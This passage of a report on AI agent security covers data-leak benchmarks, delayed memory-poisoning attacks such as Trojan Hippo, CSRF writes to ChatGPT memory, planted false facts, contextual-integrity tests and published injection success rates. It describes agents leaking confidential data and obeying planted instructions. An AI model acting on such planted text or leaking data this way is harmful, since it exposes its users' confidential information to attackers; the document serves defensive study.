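The benchmark counts a run as safe if the agent rewords the data it leaks, for example by reporting a requested salary of 120,000 as "about ten thousand a month". By this measure, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked HR data to Reddit in only 3% of runs. The agent may have disclosed the same data less precisely in some of the other 97%, but the published rate can't show whether it did.

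The scoring could also distort comparisons between products, because an agent that tends to rephrase would score better than one that copies word for word, even if readers learned just as much from both. Wang and colleagues report a violation rate of zero with their SOPGuard defence, but this means only that no exact copies of the targeted data got through. A benchmark that measures reframing would need attacks that ask for a paraphrase, a summary or a pair of averages, and a score based on what the recipient could learn from the result.

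### Redaction and ordinary reporting

Companies also restate data on purpose. The manager's employer might publish average pay in its annual report, or black out the names in a contract before showing it to a consultant. Both change the form of the data and give them to a wider audience, usually without the original label. Banning all changes of this kind would stop much ordinary office work.

A report is legitimate when someone with the authority to release the information has approved it, knowing who will receive it. A good redaction also prevents the reader from recovering what it removed. A company can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. The finance director might properly approve both payroll averages for publication without noticing that together they reveal the head's salary. Conversely, a malicious page might make the agent send out a figure too general to harm anyone,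 but the release would still be unauthorised.

The text alone often can't show whether a release is proper. In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) took all 45 malicious tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks of attacks on agents, and constructed for each a plausible situation in which a user would legitimately ask for the same action. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address looks like theft, but the user may have hired an agency to apply for a visa. One of the researchers devised these situations by hand, so they show that legitimate versions are possible but not how common they are.

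Siu and colleagues propose checking who gave the command, whether the overall task is authorised, whether each action serves that task, and whether the information may cross the relevant boundary. A hidden instruction in the questionnaire to enter average pay fails the first check, because the supplier has no authority over the manager's agent. A visible field marked "average salary" is harder to judge, because the manager told the agent to fill in the form and so arguably asked for that field too. The decision then depends on whether the agent may use figures from the salary portal for a supplier's quote, which she may never have considered.

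## Instructions and data that persist between tasks

If an agent has a persistent memory, an attacker can wait until it is handling confidential data. Without that memory, if the manager had opened the supplier's questionnaire when her agent held nothing confidential, the hidden text would have had to make the agent search for confidential data. With it, the agent can save a sentence from the page and load it back into its context three weeks later, when the manager has long since closed the tab and is working on salaries.

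### How planted text comes back

The delay depends on two automatic steps, and the user may not see either one. During or after the first task, the product writes part of what the agent read to a store that outlasts the session, such as saved memories or chat history. During a later task, it adds either the whole store or the relevant entries it finds by searching to the agent's context.

By the time the agent retrieves a planted memory, a filter that inspects incoming web pages may have nothing to find, because the agent may not have opened an outside page that day. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) also points out that retrieved memories enter the system prompt, the standing instructions to which models give the most weight, so a planted memory avoids defences built for tool output.

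*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a case in which a user gives the agent an outside document and asks a question about it. The document also contains an unrelated rule, which the agent may save. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account to the guest list. If the manager were scheduling a meeting about the acquisition, the invitation alone could reveal the deal.

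Planted text can be phrased as a fact instead of an instruction, and a filter looking for commands would miss it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads in a network guide that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain outside address, and stores this as company policy.

An agent can also turn an outsider's claim into its own record. Siu and colleagues imagine a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob cannot log in. A log entry from a spoofed address claims that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent grants him administrator rights and notes in memory that he has them. In later sessions it trusts Bob because of that note, and the spoofed address no longer appears anywhere.

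### Trojan Hippo

Das and colleagues measured how well a delayed attack called Trojan Hippo works. The attacker sends the user one email containing hidden instructions. When she asks her agent to read her mail, the agent saves the instructions to its long-term memory. They take effect only when she later raises a sensitive topic, and the agent then emails her message to the attacker. Instructions that acted in every session would be easier to notice.

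Das and colleagues attacked a simulated email assistant, testing four memory designs and five trigger topics (finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity). They used an automated search to write the attack emails, trying eight variants per round for up to 40 rounds. They then tested the best email on user messages that the search had not seen. They counted an attack as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker.

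The table shows the success rates when 100 harmless sessions separated the malicious email from the sensitive question. For GPT-5, Das and colleagues reused the emails written for GPT-5-mini, because a new search would have cost too much.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of saved facts, loaded every time | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts that a second model extracts and updates (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% |
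| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| The full history, with the oldest text cut off | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The attack did not weaken over time. With Gemini, the success rate was already high in the first session after the email and stayed high up to the hundredth. The individual figures are rough, though. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions and repeated the full-history test 20 times, 14 runs reached 100% success and the other six had much lower success rates.

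As with the split instructions, these rates apply to a patient attacker, who in this case also knows the assistant's standing instructions and memory design. They come from an email assistant, not a browsing agent. But the attack needs only a lasting memory, a way to read outside content and a way to send data out, and many browsing agents have all three.

### Four defences and what they broke

Das and colleagues tried four defences. Two keep the planted text out of memory, one makes it harder to retrieve intact, and one stops the agent from sending the data. The table gives the results for Gemini with searchable past conversations. "Usefulness" is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

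| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | Recalling the agent's own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing from a session that read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything from those sessions |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Small losses across many tasks |
| Block sending after the agent reads mail or a memory derived from it | 0% | 71% | Replying to mail |

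Shortening memories was the weakest defence because the search found shorter attacks. With Gemini and the list of saved facts, attacks still succeeded 85% of the time.

The averages include some complete failures. When the agent could save only the user's words, its success rate for recalling its own suggestions fell from 95% to 25% with Gemini and from 100% to zero with GPT-5-mini. An employee who had worked out a three-week plan with the agent would have to paste the plan back in.

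Only the last defence comes with a proof. Reading the inbox marks a session as tainted, and any memory saved in that session gets the same mark. Retrieving a marked memory taints the later session too, and a tainted session cannot send anything. The attack works only if the later session both retrieves the planted memory and sends an email, which these rules prevent however persuasive the email that planted the memory is. The proof assumes that the marks are complete. It does not cover an agent that copies tainted text into a memory marked clean, or one that hides data in the inputs of a tool the policy doesn't treat as a way of sending.

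This protection would restrict a browsing agent much more. Most of the agent's work is reading outside pages, and opening a web address can itself send data out, so a strict version of the rule would stop the agent from browsing any further after its first outside page. The rule against saving anything from a tainted session would be less restrictive, but the agent would remember very little of what it did on the web.

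### Writing to memory without the agent

An attacker may be able to write to an agent's memory without getting the agent to read anything. Soon after OpenAI launched Atlas, LayerX described a flaw that let a malicious page write to ChatGPT's memory. The page used cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is logged in. The browser attaches her cookies, so the site treats the request as hers. In this case, the request added hidden instructions to her ChatGPT memory, and ChatGPT used them the next time she asked it for something.

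In LayerX's demonstration, which targeted a programmer, ChatGPT wrote the script he wanted but added a line that downloaded code from the attacker's server. It gave only a mild warning that was easy to overlook. Because the memory was tied to the account, the instructions applied on every device and browser where the user logged in. If an employee used the same account at home and at work, clicking the link on her own laptop could also affect her ChatGPT sessions at work.

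The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas kept them logged in and, in LayerX's test, let through 97 of 103 malicious pages. LayerX, which sells browser security, withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot easily check its account. Atlas is now gone, but retiring it would not in itself fix a flaw in a ChatGPT account's memory.

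There is better evidence that people attempt this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported numerous attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, using links that open an assistant with a request already filled in. In Microsoft's illustration, the planted memory makes the assistant recommend a particular cloud provider when a company is making a large purchase. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. The aim was promotion rather than theft, but a company that chose a supplier on its assistant's advice could still lose a lot of money.

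Browsing history is even easier to write to, since every site a person visits adds to it. At Black Hat, Zenity also showed a page that ran quickly through a series of web addresses, so that the user appeared to have visited pornographic sites or looked up embarrassing illnesses. According to SC Media, all five AI browsers that Zenity tested were susceptible. An agent that accurately summarises this false history is not disobeying any instructions. If a company used an agent to review an employee's browsing in a disciplinary case, the false history could seriously harm the employee even if no data left the company.

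### Data that surface in the wrong task

Persistent memory can also cause harm without an attacker, when true information from one client, role or project turns up in work for another. Siu and colleagues give the example of a legal research agent. On Monday, while helping a lawyer with a brief, it legitimately learns the name of a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday, a lawyer from a different team asks it an unrelated question about precedent, and it names the witness, seemingly just to be helpful.

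The manager's two roles create the same risk within one account. She may ask the agent in March to plan for the acquired staff and in April to draft a hiring notice for the whole company. If the agent recalls the March work, it could write in the notice that a hiring freeze will end "once the merger closes". *AgentCollabBench* (2026) counts it as a leak when a later task reuses a private name or number, or conveys the same information in other words. The hiring notice would leak the merger by rewording.

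Saved memories can reveal a secret together even if none of them is sensitive alone. The manager might mention a visit to a foundry in one session, ask about redundancy terms for 400 people in another, and block out an announcement date in a third. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 288 synthetic cases in which an agent could state a sensitive fact only by combining information from several sessions. How the memories connected mattered more than which details they contained. A company that reviewed saved memories one at a time could therefore approve them all and still have a leak.

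An agent can reveal a secret just by what it clicks. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents learned a secret on one website and then did a task on another, where some choices revealed the secret and a more general choice did not. Suppose the manager's company has 1,400 employees, and the payroll supplier's site offers plans for up to 1,500 employees, for up to 2,500, and for "not sure yet". An agent that remembers the deal memo might choose the 2,500-employee plan, revealing to the supplier that the company expects to grow.

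### Why a fresh start hides the problem

Most tests of agents clear the context before each new task, which makes the results easier to compare but removes anything the agent might have carried over. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees an administrator's password while debugging a database on the first day and uses it for an unrelated access check on the fifth. If the tester erases the agent's memory between the two tasks, the agent passes both tests even if it would have misused the password had it still had it.

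Wang and colleagues kept the context between the two stages of their tests and found no leaks without an attacker. But the second task came directly after the first, and they would not have counted a revealing choice of payroll plan or a reworded remark about the merger as a leak.

### Planning before reading

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, propose an agent that can reuse earlier results without rereading them when it decides what to do. Their example is an invoice. On Monday the user asks the agent to fetch it and keep the details, and on Tuesday she tells the agent to pay it. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. SPA handles each request in five steps:

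1. A planning model receives the request and a description of each stored result, for example that it is an invoice with an amount and an account. It never sees the stored result itself.
2. Before any tool runs, the planner writes a complete plan in a small language. The plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a second model extract something from a text, show the user something, branch or repeat.
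3. A checker follows two labels through the plan, one for how confidential each value is and one for how far it can be trusted. A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. If any tool would receive data too confidential or too untrustworthy for it, the checker rejects the whole plan.
4. An ordinary program carries out the plan exactly as written. The second model may read hostile text, but it has no tools and cannot change the plan.
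5. SPA saves the results with their labels, and restores the labels whenever a later plan retrieves them.

The instruction in the invoice therefore never reaches the planner. A correctly planned payment could still include the account number, but the checker detects that the number came from an untrusted source and blocks it from reaching the payment tool.

It would refuse a genuine invoice for the same reason. Girrens and Wang measured how often this happens by splitting each of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark into two to five successive requests and keeping the agent's state between them.

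| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored results, no labels | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no labels | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored results disrupted little, and later plans still retrieved the right kind of result about 90% of the time when one was available. The label checks were far more disruptive, stopping about 45% of runs, mostly because an ordinary task needed to use outside data in an action that required trusted data.

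It is hard to tell how much the labels helped, because attacks almost never succeeded without them. Two of the remaining successes were runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan. Every version in the table plans before it reads, so the comparison doesn't show how much planning first helps either. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests delayed poisoning. An adaptive search like the one behind Trojan Hippo would be a much harder test.

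Planning in advance is harder for a browsing agent. AgentDojo's agents call tools with known inputs, but a browsing agent often can't know which button it needs until it has seen the page. A fixed plan would therefore suit a familiar internal system better than a supplier's new questionnaire.

### What it costs to restrict memory

The simplest safeguard is to clear the agent's memory after each task. This removes both planted instructions and leftover client data, provided it covers every store, including browsing history. But it may make the agent much less useful. In Das and colleagues' tests, Gemini's average usefulness was 18% without memory, compared with 99% with searchable past conversations, though six of the seven kinds of task required the agent to remember something. An employee who mostly asks for one-off summaries would lose much less, and for work on the acquisition, the manager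 might gladly explain the background again each time.

A company could instead keep a separate memory for each client or level of sensitivity. The manager's agent would have one for the acquisition, another for routine pay and a third for dealings with suppliers. It would still remember her preferences and past work within each. A sentence from the questionnaire could return only in supplier work, where there is less to steal. Tasks that cross the boundaries would be harder, such as estimating what the acquired staff would earn on the company's own pay scale. Somebody also has to assign each task to the right memory, and one mistake could put the deal memo in the supplier memory. Separation also doesn't help against a malicious email that arrives in the acquisition team's own correspondence. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, so how much it would hinder work in practice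 is uncertain.

The third option is to store each memory's provenance, meaning who wrote it, where the agent read it and during which task. Storing this record takes almost nothing away from the user, and after discovering the attack, an administrator could use it to delete everything that came from the supplier's site. The record prevents harm only if the software checks it before using the memory, and how much the user loses depends on how strict that check is. Under SPA's strict version, the agent failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A milder rule might let the agent use the supplier's text as information but require it to ask the manager before acting on it.

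Features that make memory more convenient can also make it harder to track where information came from. Mem0, for example, merges new facts with old ones and removes contradictions. If it combined the manager's own note about pay reporting with a sentence from the supplier's questionnaire, a cautious system would have to treat the whole entry as no more trustworthy than the supplier.

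## How far the model's own judgement protects data

The hidden text in the supplier's questionnaire may fail to extract data even if no software outside the model blocks it. The model may recognise that the text comes from the page and has no authority over the task. Or it may mistake the text for part of the form but still conclude that a payroll supplier shouldn't receive figures for pay by grade.

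The first outcome depends on how well the model refuses injected instructions, and the second on how well it judges whether a flow of data is appropriate. A model can have one ability without the other. It might ignore every injected instruction and still mention the merger in a hiring notice, because the merger explains when the hiring freeze will end. It might also judge correctly what suppliers should see, but accept a web page's claim that the company's purchasing rules allow an exception.

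AI developers now publish test results for the first ability. Researchers have tested the second mostly without an attacker, because an office agent has to make such judgements every day.

### What makes a flow of data proper

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's account of privacy, is one way to describe the second ability. On this account, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, such as a hospital or a personnel department, so no fact is simply private or public.

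Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information moves, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent or because the law requires it. Suppose the HR manager sends the salary bands to the finance director for next year's budget. The table shows how changing any one parameter could make this flow improper.

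| Parameter | Proper flow | Change that could make it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The HR manager | A contractor who saw the bands on a shared screen |
| Recipient | The finance director | The payroll supplier |
| Subject | The company's own employees | The competitor's employees, whose pay she knows only from the deal |
| Type | Pay by grade | Medical reasons for absence |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the budget | For use in the director's own pay negotiation |

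An agent rarely has all five. If the manager types "send Daniel the pay figures", the agent may be able to look up Daniel's job, but its context probably doesn't include the terms on which he may have the figures, so it has to guess from what is normal in offices.

### An office test with no attacker

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well agents make such guesses. Among earlier benchmarks, ConfAIde and CI-Bench gave models fixed cases to reason about, PrivacyLens tested agents as they carried out tasks, and CIMemories measured how violations add up when a model has persistent memory. According to Fu and colleagues, these mainly concerned daily life and often tested one flow at a time, with short pieces of information. An office agent retrieves many long documents at once, and some parts may be fit to send while others are not.

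CI-Work has 125 cases, 25 for each direction a message can take: up to a superior, down to staff, across to a peer, diagonally to another part of the organisation, and out to an external party. In each case, an employee asks the agent to gather material from tools such as email, chat and calendars, then send a message based on it. The agent can normally find four items the recipient needs and four on the same subject that they should not receive. For example, a manager asks the agent to send a programmer a summary of the quality problems in his recent code, and related material reveals that management has discussed putting him on a performance improvement plan.

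Gemini 3 Pro helped write most of the basic scenarios, and GPT-5.2 generated the items. GPT-5.2 then sorted the items into essential and sensitive without seeing the intended labels, and rewrote any whose intended label differed from its own. During the test, a simulator placed the sensitive items inside realistic documents, such as meeting transcripts that also contained harmless material.

A model judge checked which items appeared in the agent's final message. Leakage is the average share of sensitive items that the agent disclosed, violation is the share of cases in which it disclosed at least one, and conveyance is the average share of needed items that it passed on.

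| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

(The results name Grok-3, although the paper's appendix lists Grok-4.)

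DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out nearly half of what recipients needed, so it may have scored well partly because it sent little. Across models and directions, conveying more of the needed items tended to go with leaking more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. But the trade-off is not fixed, since GPT-4.1 conveyed 99.5% of the needed items in messages to external parties and disclosed 2.4% of the sensitive ones.

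Models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and less to subordinates than to superiors. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 36% of messages to superiors and in 17% of messages to external parties. This suggests that models roughly account for rank and company boundaries. They were less reliable at judging whether a particular recipient should receive a particular fact. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent revealing the walk-away price during a negotiation, the kind of figure in the manager's deal memo.

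The CI-Work results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who saw no leaks when their agents moved between two sites without an attacker. But the private data in Wang and colleagues' tests was unrelated to the second task. In CI-Work, the sensitive items concern the same subject as the message, so the agent has to decide what to leave out.

Three office employees checked a sample of 25 cases. Their answers matched the benchmark's labels on 82.5% to 95% of items, and each pair of employees agreed on 81% to 88.5%. Sensible colleagues therefore disagree about some of what CI-Work counts as a mistake. The judge's verdict differed from the employees' majority view on 43 items, and in 38 of those the judge had missed a disclosure, so the true leakage rates may be somewhat higher.

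Because the data are synthetic and OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5, the figures are a poor guide to how often a current product leaks data. They do show that models can leak data in workplace settings without any malicious text.

### Pressure, size and added instructions

Fu and colleagues also tested what makes GPT-5 leak more. When they raised the number of needed and sensitive items from one of each to 12 of each, violations became more common, but the agent disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items. Conveyance also fell. Longer documents increased both conveyance and leakage. After a morning in the salary portal and the deal memo, the manager's agent would be working with long documents and many items.

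Leaks also increased substantially when the user asked the agent to be thorough and concrete, as a conscientious employee might easily do. Violations nearly doubled in a stronger version, where the user listed material for the agent to draw on without first removing the sensitive parts. Conveyance also declined, so the pressure did not make the messages more useful.

The stronger version is a questionable test of judgement. In the published example, the manager tells the agent to mention the possible performance plan and the delayed promotion. An agent that obeys may break a norm, but it also follows a clear order from someone who presumably knows the facts. Whether it should refuse, ask or comply depends on the employer's policy as much as on the model.

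Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more of the necessary information but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long documents, and that large ones prioritize the user's request over unstated norms. Three versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, and larger models committed fewer violations in CIMemories. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced leaks only slightly.

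Two added instructions helped more, but both also lowered conveyance. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3% and conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. An instruction to consider the roles of sender and recipient, and whether each item was appropriate, reduced violations to 22.1% and lowered conveyance only to 84.9%. Going by these figures, if the manager's employer added the second instruction to its agent, about one message in five would still contain something it shouldn't.

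### Training, marking and detection

Developers use three main methods to make a model refuse injected instructions. The first is to train the model on which instructions take priority. In a typical training example, the user asks for a summary of a page, and the page tells the model to send an email. The developer rewards the model for writing the summary. With enough examples, the model should learn to give a web page less authority than its user, similar to the order of trust Chu recommends.

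This training depends on the model detecting a conflict, but an attacker can hide the conflict, as Zenity Labs did with a fake accept button in a meeting invitation.

A second method marks untrusted text so that the model can identify its source. The software might put a rare character between the words of a web page, then tell the model to read text in this form but not obey it. Microsoft uses one such technique, called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

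Marking text with its source doesn't show the agent how far the user wants it to follow that text. The manager needs her agent to follow the questionnaire's visible labels, such as the one for headcount, but they carry the same mark as the hidden request for pay data. An attacker may also try to imitate trusted text, as Zenity Labs did by copying the format of Comet's internal reminders.

The third method is a detector, usually a separate model that checks incoming material for injected instructions. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach the model that plans Gemini's actions. Anthropic calls its detectors probes. Researchers have also proposed detectors for browsers, as in BrowseSafe. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe BrowseSafe as combining defences in the model with changes to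 the architecture around it.

A detector for web pages has to raise very few false alarms, because genuine injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about eight affected pages per million in their web archive. A detector that caught all eight but wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million pages, or 125 for every real injection. If the product stopped work at each alarm, employees would soon want to switch it off. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then more attacks get through.

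Anthropic measured how much protection its probes add in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a model's tests). It used Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes, with 200 attempts per scenario. When the older Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, probes reduced the share of successful attempts in coding from 7.0% to 2.1%. When the same model operated a graphical interface, probes reduced it only from 7.1% to 5.1%. This may be because instructions are harder to detect in a screenshot than in plain text, though Anthropic doesn't test this explanation.

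### Published rates for browser agents

The browser test in the Opus 5 system card is closer to the manager's situation. It has 129 scenarios that Anthropic kept out of training, each arranged so that the agent is certain to see the attack. Professional testers wrote the attacks and had ten attempts per scenario. A program checked whether each attack achieved its goal.

Anthropic ran the agent in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, both without safeguards and with "auto mode", which combines the probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting.

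| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks, and the newest or most capable model is not necessarily the safest. Only 0.45% of attack attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded in coding, but the model did badly in the browser. Reasoning did not help consistently. Opus 4.8 fell for fewer browser attacks without reasoning (17.8%) than with it, but for more coding attacks (17.4%). A company therefore can't infer a browser agent's resistance from its coding results.

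The weaker models depended largely on auto mode for protection. Mythos 5 followed nearly a third of the attacks on its own and none with auto mode. The probes alone achieved little on graphical interfaces, so the classifier on outgoing actions may account for much of the improvement, but the browser test didn't measure the two separately.

Finding no failures in 129 scenarios does not rule out failures in others. If one scenario in a hundred were breakable, a test of this size would still find none about 27% of the time. The testers also used a fixed set of scenarios, whereas a real attacker can look for one that the set left out.

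Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, resisted injection better than earlier Haiku models but less well than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. When operating a computer, Haiku 5.5 also refused harmful requests from its own user more often than the two larger models did, so a model that is better at refusing harmful requests can still be worse at resisting injection.

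Gray Swan's benchmark also allows a comparison between developers. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government AI institutes and several AI companies, including Anthropic. It uses 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models, in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
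|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, testing its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead. But the ranking depends on the type of attack. GPT-5.6 Luna is last here, but it was the most resistant of the seven models that Lee and colleagues attacked with split instructions.

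Older figures are not a reliable baseline because the tests keep changing. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, in a test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment. The higher figure for the later Opus 4.8 may reflect a harder test as much as a weaker model.

All these rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *The attacker moves second*, which Anthropic cites on this point, Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past published defences with attacks that adapted to them.

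### A 1% failure rate over 200 hostile pages

In late 2025, an attack success rate of about 1% was a good result for a browser agent, but PYMNTS described that rate as a meaningful risk.

If each hostile page has a probability *p* of hijacking the agent, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* pages succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 200:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

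The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore about 87%, whether one person opens all 200 pages or 200 employees open one each.

Repeated attempts at an attack probably don't succeed or fail independently. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the first-attempt rate would imply about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Assuming independence here would have overestimated the attack's success slightly within ten attempts and greatly within 100.

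The browser test shows the same effect. If Opus 5's 3.7% failure rate had applied equally to every attempt, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. They succeeded in only 11, on average more than four times in each. The model is nearly immune to attack in some situations and quite vulnerable in others. An attacker who finds a situation where it is vulnerable can use it again, perhaps against many employees.

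When successful attacks cluster, the company is more likely to have none and also more likely to have many, but the expected number stays the same. At an average success rate of 1%, the expected number from 200 hostile pages is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

The usual reply is that an agent will encounter far fewer than 200 hostile pages. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, it would have to read about 25 million ordinary web pages to encounter 200 injections, and nearly all of those would be written for some purpose other than theft. Anthropic adds that its testers could tune their attacks to the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt.

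That reply works better for the open web than for email. An attacker who wants the deal memo can email everyone on the acquisition team instead of waiting for the manager to find a malicious page. He can first refine the message on his own account, as Zenity Labs did.

A company can also add layers of defence. If the model follows 1% of injections, a second check misses 10%, and the two fail independently, one injection in a thousand succeeds. The chance that at least one of 200 injections succeeds then falls from 87% to about 18%.

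Anthropic argues that its two safeguards fail independently, since one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. That separation makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. An injection worded as an ordinary form instruction may pass the first check, and the resulting submission may pass the second because the user had asked for a form. The second layer can also let through far more than the 10% in the example. VentureBeat reported that, within 200 attempts, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

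### Whether a better model could ever be enough

Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite OpenAI as acknowledging that perfect protection at the model level is impossible. In December 2025, OpenAI made the somewhat weaker claim that such attacks are unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Anthropic treats the problem more as a rate that it can keep lowering with better training and more safeguards. Some commentators go further, such as The Decoder in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That headline is based on the 0% result in the browser test, which Opus 5 achieved with auto mode. On its own, the model followed 3.7% of the attacks, so the best result for browser agents so far also supports using safeguards in addition to the model.

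Google says that "no detector catches every injection attempt", so it uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner call model-level defence an arms race, in which new attacks keep defeating known defences. They are most concerned about products whose security depends on a model's training. In their early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included content from embedded frames in its summaries, but in the final tests it consistently left that content out. The researchers suspect that this restriction came from the model's training or instructions, in which case a change to the model or a clever page might remove it. Firefox's assistant, by contrast, receives only the text of the outer page, so no wording on that page can make it reveal a frame.

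Chu makes the more sweeping claim that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results. Chu places the tools through which injections arrive in a separate layer from the underlying model. Yet Opus 5 on its own resisted far more browser attacks than Opus 4.8, so a better model does help, though it doesn't guarantee protection.

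None of the companies or academics claims that a model can be perfect, but they disagree about how much a company should rely on a low average failure rate. The average is measured on a set of test attacks, while a determined attacker looks for a case in which the model fails. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for an agent that compares public prices, but if an agent holds the deal memo, a single failure could make the company lose the acquisition.

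Even if developers won the arms race over injection, agents would still have to judge which data to send. In CI-Work, GPT-5 got this wrong in more than a quarter of cases, with no attacker present. Newer models may well do better, but some of these judgements depend on facts the model doesn't have, such as the finance colleague's real reason for wanting the salary bands.

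## Limiting what the agent can read and where it can act

A company depends less on its agent's judgement if the agent never has the pay data and the supplier's questionnaire in the same session. Settings and software outside the model can keep the two apart, however convincing the hidden text is. But this separation limits what the agent can do, and often rules out the tasks that made it worth having.

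### Leaving out one of three conditions

Willison's "lethal trifecta" suggests that an attacker needs access to private data, malicious text that the agent will read and a way to send the data out, so removing any one of them stops the theft. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE* that a browsing agent meets all three conditions with only its ordinary tools for viewing and operating pages. A company therefore can't solve the problem by removing one unusual feature.

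Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change something. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so it also covers attacks like Zenity's on GitHub, where the agent changed a setting and made private code public.

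The manager could follow the rule by splitting her work into sessions. In one, the agent compares salary bands in the portal and reads nothing from outside. In another, it fills in the questionnaire with no access to internal systems, and she types the headcount herself. If she wants it to read the deal memo alongside a supplier's proposal, it may only answer in the chat. The rule prevents theft, but hidden text in the proposal could still distort the agent's answer.

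### Separate profiles and narrow tools

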